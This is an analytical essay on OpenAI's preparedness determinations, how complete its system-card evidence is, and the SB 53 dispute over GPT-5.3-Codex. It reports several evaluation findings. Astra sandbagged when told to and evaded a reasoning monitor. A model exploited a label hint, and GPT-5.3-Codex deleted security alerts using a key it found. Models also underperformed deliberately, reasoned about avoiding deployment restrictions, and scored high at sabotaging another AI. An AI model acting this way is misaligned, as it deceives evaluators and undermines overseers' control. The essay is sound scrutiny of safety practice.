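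The GPT-5.2 card is harder to reconcile with that warning. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in cybersecurity, but also that GPT-5.2, like its predecessors, had no plausible chance of reaching High. The two cards do not strictly contradict each other, since the November warning was about future models. GPT-5.2 also scored 11 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a test of breaking into web applications. But "no plausible chance" is a much stronger claim than "does not reach High", and it is an odd claim to make about a model roughly as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had prompted calls for faster work on safeguards.

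A week later, OpenAI repeated the "near future" warning for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding. Both Codex reports from this period included the warning, while both reports on general-purpose models used the "no plausible chance" wording. OpenAI may have reused the text from the previous report in each product line. If so, the change in wording between December 11 and December 18 is weak evidence of a change in its assessment.

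In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI also explained more concretely what High means in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first condition seems harder to meet than the framework's wording, which does not mention zero-days. The second seems easier, because it requires only assistance, whereas the framework refers to automation. OpenAI presented these conditions as an explanation of the existing threshold and did not discuss whether they changed it.

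The warning in the Codex reports soon proved correct. Early in 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. On March 5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. Twelve weeks earlier, OpenAI had said GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High, so someone who read only the reports on general-purpose models would have had no warning.

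### The benefits and costs of precaution

Precaution makes sense when the possible harm is so severe. Proving that a model helps novices make biological weapons could require long laboratory studies with human participants, and releasing the model without safeguards in the meantime would be reckless. Adding safeguards early also gives the company time to find their weaknesses before it has to rely on them for a more dangerous model.

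The safeguards can hinder legitimate users. In tests on deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of the content that ChatGPT agent's second monitor flagged as dangerous was not, and the monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous content. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more real threats, and said it was building a programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted version. Applying High safeguards too early therefore makes a product less useful to some researchers, which gives a company a commercial reason not to use the label without good grounds.

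The phrase "treated as High" is much less useful for informing the public, because it can describe a model just short of the threshold or one well past it. Version 2 has only two thresholds, so OpenAI has no further level to announce until a model reaches Critical. A model that clearly helped novices make a known biological weapon could receive the same determination as GPT-5, which OpenAI believed had not quite reached that point.

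OpenAI could keep the early safeguards and still be clearer by reporting how capable it thinks a model is separately from which safeguards it will apply. It came close in the GPT-5 card, where it said the model was on the cusp of High capability and explained why it was applying the High safeguards anyway. But it did not say what would count as "definitive evidence", so readers could not tell which future result would lead OpenAI to conclude that the model had reached High capability.

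## How much evidence the published preparedness sections contain

Without a stated standard of proof, readers have to judge OpenAI's determinations from the test results in its system cards. To check a determination, an outsider needs to know:

- what the test consists of and how many questions or tasks it has;
- how well people do on it (the human baseline);
- how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, for example with better prompts, more tools or repeated attempts, which researchers call elicitation;
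- what score would have changed the decision;
- how OpenAI got from the scores to the decision.

A score of 45% means little to a reader who does not know whether OpenAI would have worried at 50% or only at 90%.

### Three tests from the o3 card

In the o3 card of April 2025, OpenAI placed the model below High in all three tracked categories.

#### Biology

One of the four biology tests, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, measures whether a model can fix a failed laboratory procedure. Each question gives a published procedure with a serious error inserted, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks for the correction. OpenAI adapted 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, making them harder by requiring short written answers.

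OpenAI also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below 54%, and only one scored above 42%. It was a version of o3 with web access that OpenAI had trained to answer any request, however dangerous.

OpenAI described the test well, but did not say whether 42%, 54% or some other score would have indicated a High rating. It said it had tried extra training, prompting and supporting software "where relevant", but did not specify which of these it used for this test. It also did not explain how it graded the written answers.

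The missing threshold matters because the biology results were mixed. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, o3 beat the 80th-percentile scientist's score (63%) but not the scientists' consensus score (80%). OpenAI reported both baselines but didn't say which one it used as the threshold.

#### Hacking

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. It gave the model a computer with standard hacking tools, ran each challenge 16 times and reported success within 12 attempts. o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones.

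OpenAI described the tools and attempts well but gave no human baseline. One of its own experts had sorted the challenges by difficulty. OpenAI said it compared the results with thresholds "established by the Preparedness Framework", but the published framework gives no threshold scores for these challenges. OpenAI concluded that o3, which scored 59% at the professional level, did not "sufficiently succeed" there, but readers could not tell what higher score would have been sufficient.

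In a second hacking test, the model had to attack two small simulated networks. Neither o3 nor o4-mini succeeded without being given part of the solution, so OpenAI did not consider them a high risk for autonomous operations. The rule seemed clearer for this test, since a reader could reasonably have inferred that solving a network unaided would change the assessment.

For the GPT-5 card four months later, OpenAI ran 30 trials on each of five networks. GPT-5's small reasoning model solved the easier of the two original networks twice without help. ChatGPT agent, which had failed in all 16 trials for its own card, solved it once. OpenAI kept both models below High because the network required little skill. That judgement is defensible, since OpenAI had deliberately made the network easy, but readers did not learn that solving it was insufficient for a High rating until a model had solved it.

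OpenAI also relied on comparisons between models, noting that GPT-5's main reasoning model performed about as well as o3 on the hacking tests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises this practice across the industry, arguing that a company that compares each model with earlier AI systems instead of with people or non-AI tools can come to treat growing danger as ordinary progress.

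#### AI self-improvement

In the OpenAI PRs test, the model tries to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) The model gets the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests check the result. o3 succeeded 44% of the time and o4-mini 39%.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks the test included, so readers cannot work out the margin of error. With 50 tasks, the margin around 44% would be about 14 percentage points either way, and with 500 it would be about four. The test had no separate human baseline, although an employee had completed each task at least once. OpenAI said its models performed poorly on its more realistic and open-ended tests, which suggested that they lacked the abilities required for High, but it did not say what score would have suggested otherwise.

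| What a reader needs | Biology: ProtocolQA | Hacking: capture the flag | Self-improvement: OpenAI PRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and size | Given: 108 questions | Partly given: "over 100" challenges, but no number for each level | Partly given: no number of tasks |
| Human baseline | Given: 42% median, 54% consensus | Missing | Missing |
| Elicitation | Partly given | Mostly given | Partly given |
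| Score that would change the decision | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Reasoning from score to decision | Very brief | Very brief | Brief |

A test result can mislead even when the test is well described. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported a test of 20 real research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5's reasoning model solved 2%, which looked like strong evidence that it was far from the High threshold. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had dropped the test, partly because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

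### How outsiders scored the reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and the interpretation of the results. The standard measures how fully a company reports a test, so a company could score well with a poor test.

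*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently scored every relevant criterion, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

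The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The Claude report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19. By this measure, OpenAI's reporting was comparable to Anthropic's and more complete than Google's.

Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what would have changed its conclusion. The most important gap in the o3 card was therefore common to all three companies. All three scorers had helped write the checklist, which the companies did not have when they wrote their reports. The scorers acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores.

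Their closest look at o3 shows how an omitted detail can change a result's meaning. In the o3 card, o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test from SecureBio, which suggests that the newer model was no better. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder version, published after the card, in which the model must identify every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used but not how the format might affect the comparison. It had switched to the harder version by the time it published the GPT-5 card.

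Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised the GPT-4o scorecard, was harsher in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025. He argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, even when the scores looked high. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of helping novices create biological threats, but did not explain how it had reached that view or what would change it.

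This is his strongest criticism, and the three tests above support it, but some of his details are less reliable. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on three of the biology tests, but the released o3 scored below even the median scientist on ProtocolQA. He also cited deep research's 70% on professional hacking challenges as its score without web access, which was actually 47%.

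Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were. He argued that allowing several attempts better reflects real use, because people can often try again or easily pick the best result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow the model several attempts. OpenAI allowed twelve attempts at hacking challenges but reported single-attempt scores for most AI research tasks.

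#### Broader transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The indicators cover far more than tests of dangerous capabilities. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI ranked in the middle, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

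Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators, made several of them stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall does not show that companies published less than before.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic in the same year is more informative. Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy almost every indicator that OpenAI satisfied, and some that OpenAI did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI submitted its own report, on o3, while the researchers prepared Anthropic's. This gave OpenAI an advantage, since companies that prepared their own reports generally scored considerably higher.

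Two projects from 2026 continue this work, but neither can settle whether a determination is right. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* measures how well 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. *Evaluation Cards* describes a system for collecting published test results and scoring how completely companies document them. It warns that a company could present a high completeness score as proof that its tests are good. It also does not judge whether a model's test score is acceptable for safety, which OpenAI has to decide when it makes a preparedness determination.

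### What changed in the GPT-6 Astra card

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting much more about its biology tests, but its reporting on the other two categories had improved less. The table applies the same checklist to one test from each category in the Astra card. OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges because they were too easy for newer models.

| What a reader needs | Biology: ProtocolQA | Hacking: ExploitBench | Self-improvement: research debugging |
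|---|---|---|---|
| Content and size | 108 questions | 41 known flaws in a browser component | 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments |
| Human baseline | 19 scientists | Missing | Staff took hours to days per bug |
| Elicitation | Partly given | Mostly given | Mostly missing |
| Astra's score | 41%, or 45% counting refusals as correct | 100% | 78% |
| Score that would change the decision | 54%, as a guide | Missing | Exists, but not published |
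| Reasoning from score to decision | Given, but no rule for combining tests | Experts' judgement against the written definition | Score is below the unpublished threshold |

#### Biology

OpenAI published an "indicative threshold" for each of the four biology tests it uses to judge High capability. Astra exceeded three of the thresholds. Models often refuse dangerous questions, which can make them look less capable than they are, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

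| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result of the laboratory-knowledge test depended on how refusals were scored. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores differ by 16 refusals. Counting them all as correct is a cautious choice, but Astra would also have exceeded the threshold if they had been left out, because it got about 86% of the other 44 questions right.

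Readers can do this calculation only because OpenAI published the threshold, the number of questions and both scores. OpenAI also disclosed that the laboratory-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench might have become too easy to be useful. It did not say how many thresholds a model must exceed to count as High. It treated Astra as High as a precaution and said laboratory studies with people might still change that conclusion.

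Readers can also compare o3's scores with the published thresholds, though OpenAI may have used different ones in 2025. The model scored 44% on SecureBio's version of the virology test, above the 31% threshold, but fell below the thresholds for ProtocolQA and the laboratory-knowledge test. Exceeding one of the three thresholds is consistent with OpenAI's description of its models as on the cusp of High.

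But these results depend on which experts OpenAI chose for comparison. It based the laboratory-knowledge threshold on the scientists' consensus, and the virology and TroubleshootingBench thresholds on the 80th-percentile expert. If it had used the 80th percentile throughout, o3 would have exceeded the laboratory-knowledge threshold too. The basis for the ProtocolQA threshold is unclear, because OpenAI described 54% as the consensus score in the o3 card and as the 80th-percentile score in the Astra card.

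OpenAI was similarly open about its tests for the Critical threshold in biology. It gave provisional thresholds for four tests and based three of those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra crossed none of the four thresholds. On a test that involved predicting how mutations affect a protein, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI also explained why it was retiring an older test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Some versions of the model had worked out from a label containing "single_true" that there was only one right answer.

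#### Hacking

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's perfect score may overstate its ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled.

The more persuasive evidence came from unscored exercises. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

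A demonstration like this can support a Critical determination without a numerical threshold, because the framework defines Critical partly as the ability to develop such attacks without human help. The definition also requires that the model can do so in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only two targets. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI published these limits alongside the successes, so readers can judge how well the evidence fits the definition.

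#### AI self-improvement

The self-improvement section is the weakest. In the main debugging test, Astra found and fixed 32 of 41 bugs (78.05%) that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI said this was below its threshold for High but did not publish the threshold.

The threshold could be as low as 33 bugs, which would put Astra one bug away from exceeding it, or as high as 41, which would leave a much larger gap. The public would have much less warning in the first case, and OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing one number.

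Results in the Astra card also give a reason to be careful about concluding that any model is below a threshold. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they do not show that it held back in the preparedness tests. But the experiments weaken determinations based on low scores more than those based on successful attacks, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more broadly that tests are not yet good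 enough to rule out a harmful capability.

### Whether the reasons for withholding detail hold up

#### Misuse

Some details are dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. It also kept its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, but shared them with selected outside reviewers.

In the GPT-6.2 card of November 2026, OpenAI describes an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get the model to suggest new biological threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI published only the experts' overall verdict, that the model showed "weakness" at this task. Withholding the ideas was sensible because they could have helped an attacker, but readers have no independent way to judge the verdict.

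McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give the sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI security institute, and publish its statement about them. That would have suited the pandemic exercise. For less sensitive material, a company can redact the dangerous parts and publish the rest, as OpenAI did with example questions in a 2024 study of biological threats.

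The risk of misuse does not explain the missing thresholds. Knowing that OpenAI would worry if a model fixed 35 of 41 bugs would not help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI has already published thresholds in biology, the category where it is most concerned about dangerous information.

#### Leaked test questions

If a company publishes a test's questions and answers, a later model may be trained on them and score well by remembering the answers. Astra's use of a remembered flaw in ExploitBench shows a similar problem, so OpenAI has good reason to keep whole tests private.

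OpenAI can describe its private tests without publishing them. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished laboratory procedures, yet the GPT-5 card disclosed that it has 52 procedures with three questions each, and that 12 experts had taken it. These details let readers see a weakness in the baseline, the experts' 80th percentile score, which depends on the best two or three scores when only 12 people take the test. Reed and colleagues also argue that publishing a single example question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test and would help readers understand what it measures.

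#### Trade secrets

OpenAI's self-improvement tests use its own code and research problems, which it understandably does not want competitors to see. Its methods for getting the best performance out of a model may also be commercially valuable. But publishing the number of tasks and the threshold would reveal little about the code, problems or methods, and OpenAI did publish the number of tasks for the debugging test.

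*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of information a company could give outside evaluators. At the lowest level, the company makes statements about its internal tests, including any conflicting results. The middle level adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest level, evaluators receive the full internal reports, with methods, thresholds and results.

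For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR summarised assurances, including that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. A reviewer with access to the full internal reports could check such assurances without competitors seeing the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. It defines frontier AI to include systems up to a year behind the best, so an assessment could also cover many cheaper models.

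A weakness of confidential review is that the public must trust the reviewer. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Readers can rely much more on a reviewer's favorable conclusion when they know those details. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone cannot build the trust that public transparency can.

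#### The need for judgement

A better argument against fixed thresholds is that a company needs to use judgement, because tests become too easy and a model can pass one for reasons unrelated to the danger. OpenAI thought the tests behind two of the three biology thresholds Astra exceeded might have become too easy, so an automatic rule could have given the wrong answer.

A published threshold does not have to be binding. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance what kind of evidence would signal a substantially higher risk, but remain free to change their interpretation later. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests in its Claude 4 report, although AI Lab Watch complained that the company mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests mattered most.

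OpenAI said in the GPT-6.2 card that it had no threshold for a new test in which the model runs a simulated laboratory. For Astra's debugging test, it had a threshold and used it to justify its determination, so the difficulty of setting one does not explain why it kept the number private.

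## Reporting becomes a legal duty: SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Until 2026, OpenAI risked little more than criticism when a system card was late or missing, because its promises to publish were voluntary. On January 1, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model and to follow their published safety policies. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

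According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024 and signed SB 53 only after lawmakers softened it in response to industry pressure. An analysis for the California Assembly called the law a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

### Which models and developers the law covers

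The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as a multiplication. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model even though neither stage would have passed the threshold alone.

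A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The fines and the most demanding duties apply only to large developers, and OpenAI accepts that it is one.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law's threshold is much lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands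 of victims.

### What a transparency report must contain

A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise:

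- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- any other steps it took under its safety framework.

A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The law therefore sets a deadline, which OpenAI's earlier promises did not. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a tester such as METR early access therefore does not trigger the duty, but releasing the model to paying subscribers does. If the law had applied in February 2025, and the model behind deep research had passed the compute threshold, OpenAI could not legally have waited 23 days to publish the card.

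The law is less strict about evidence. It requires summaries, but does not mention test scores, human baselines or the results that would have changed a decision. A paragraph as short as the one on preparedness in the GPT-5.1 addendum might well be enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

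Developers also have a lot of say over which updates count as substantial modifications, because the law leaves them to explain in their own frameworks how they decide.

### The duty to follow a published framework

Each large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from its internal use of models. The law lets the developer set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. The developer must comply with the framework it has in force. It can change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

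The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework could still violate the duty to follow it.

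Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

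Only the state attorney general can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations.

### Whether GPT-4.1 would have needed a report

Under SB 53, whether a model like GPT-4.1 needs a report depends on how much computing power was used to train it, rather than on whether it was at the frontier. OpenAI did not disclose that figure when it launched GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot say for certain whether the model would qualify. If training took more than 10^26 operations, a release under the same circumstances today would require a report on launch day. This would be true even though o3 was more capable, GPT-4.1 added no new type of input or output, and OpenAI at first offered it only to developers, who are third parties.

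If the total was below the threshold, OpenAI would not have to publish a report, however good the model was at coding or hacking. GPT-4.1 mini and nano, the smaller models released with it, are even more likely to fall below the threshold. The law is unclear on whether the total for a distilled model includes the training of the larger model it imitates. A company could therefore train a very capable model with little compute and release it without a report.

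Publishing a report under the law would have ended the dispute over whether OpenAI owed one, but it might not have satisfied OpenAI's critics. The launch post already covered much of the basic information, such as what the model was for. The law would also have required a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessments carried out under OpenAI's framework, but it does not prescribe particular tests, so the report might still have left out the four ratings and main scores that readers lacked.

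By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model is covered, which they cannot do now unless the company discloses how much computing power it used.

### GPT-5.3-Codex's High determination

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, and published its system card the same day. In it, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed the rules for a High model.

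OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on a test of breaking into web applications, compared with 87% for the older model. It improved most clearly on simulated networks, succeeding at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight.

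OpenAI said that strong results on all three tests were necessary but not sufficient for High capability. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology, but this time it said outright that it could not rule out High capability. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less careful on social media, where he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

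The card describes extensive safeguards against malicious users, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking the identity of people who often use advanced hacking features. The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards meant to prevent harm from a misaligned model, for example one that deceives its developers or sabotages their research.

### The disputed passages

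The argument depends on four passages in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, three of which mention autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. It is a "research category", which means OpenAI studies it but does not formally test for it in every covered release.

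| Where it appears | What it says | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | OpenAI's |
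| Potential response to long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Mostly the critics' |
| Types of safeguard against a misaligned model | Includes the claim that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously | The critics' |

In a note near the end of the card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

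This reading makes sense as a description of the danger, because a model that can break out of a restricted computer but soon loses track of its plan is unlikely to sabotage a research programme. The framework pairs each set of safeguards with a risk, so reading the two together is reasonable. The requirement for a misalignment report also appears in the row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with that ability.

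But the critics have the better reading of the text. The safeguards entry already applies only to large-scale internal deployments, and OpenAI could have added a second condition about autonomy. The list of safeguard types also supports the critics, because if a lack of autonomy is one of the claims a company can make in a safeguards report, it looks like something OpenAI has to demonstrate in the report, not a reason to skip it.

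If the critics are right that a High capability in any category triggers a misalignment report, OpenAI had arguably owed one since July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. This could mean that OpenAI had been breaking the rule for months, or that it had never understood the rule that way.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The blogger thezvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and reported that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the company's explanations unconvincing. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

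OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the note, since outsiders might not have noticed the problem otherwise. But the company interpreted its own rule in its favour on the day it released the first model to which the rule clearly mattered. Revising the framework first, with a public explanation, would have been more convincing.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's interpretation helps it only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. But OpenAI said in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The model scored about 77% on TerminalBench 2.0, compared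 with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to thezvi.

The card's other results are mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making meaningful progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". On one network, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task.

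However, the security company Irregular reported that when the model stopped without solving a challenge, it had often asked for hints or given up, despite instructions not to. The model also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Both results are signs of limited autonomy, but neither sets an upper limit on it.

thezvi made the strongest objection to OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where its tests were weaker. The comparison is not exact, because the framework has no formal High threshold for long-range autonomy. But the reason for caution is the same, since a mistake could leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

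The card also describes OpenAI's monitoring of internally deployed models, which had been running for five months and covered all internal use of Codex with standard tools. OpenAI said this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment, because it happened after the fact. OpenAI did think the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment.

Apollo Research's tests partly supported this view. The model rarely acted deceptively, but it sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge tests and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When told to sabotage another AI model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

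### The legal complaint and the official response

OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The allegation assumes that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework in February 2026. In its reported reply, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but did not dispute that it was binding.

If the Preparedness Framework was binding, the attorney general could argue that OpenAI had failed to comply with it, or had misled the public about its compliance. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that treating the launch as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", which many readers would take to mean all of them. The good-faith exemption could protect that statement, especially since the note later in the card explains OpenAI's position. The exemption would not excuse a failure to apply a required safeguard, so a court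 would have to decide what the framework required.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public finding or fine on the February allegation appears to have followed. The office did subpoena OpenAI in September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the incident also led the Midas Project to renew its complaint about the missing safeguards.

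The case shows a problem with making companies' own policies legally enforceable. The more detailed a company's commitments are, the more ways it has to break the law. thezvi noted that the law would in effect punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. He also thought the possible fines were too small to delay a launch by even a day.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's later account, Gallagher pointed out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release. She compared the $1 million maximum penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, and proposed that outside experts write the safety standards, as they do for financial accounting. She also cited the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees the law's flexibility as a strength because the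 technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to know the best standards.

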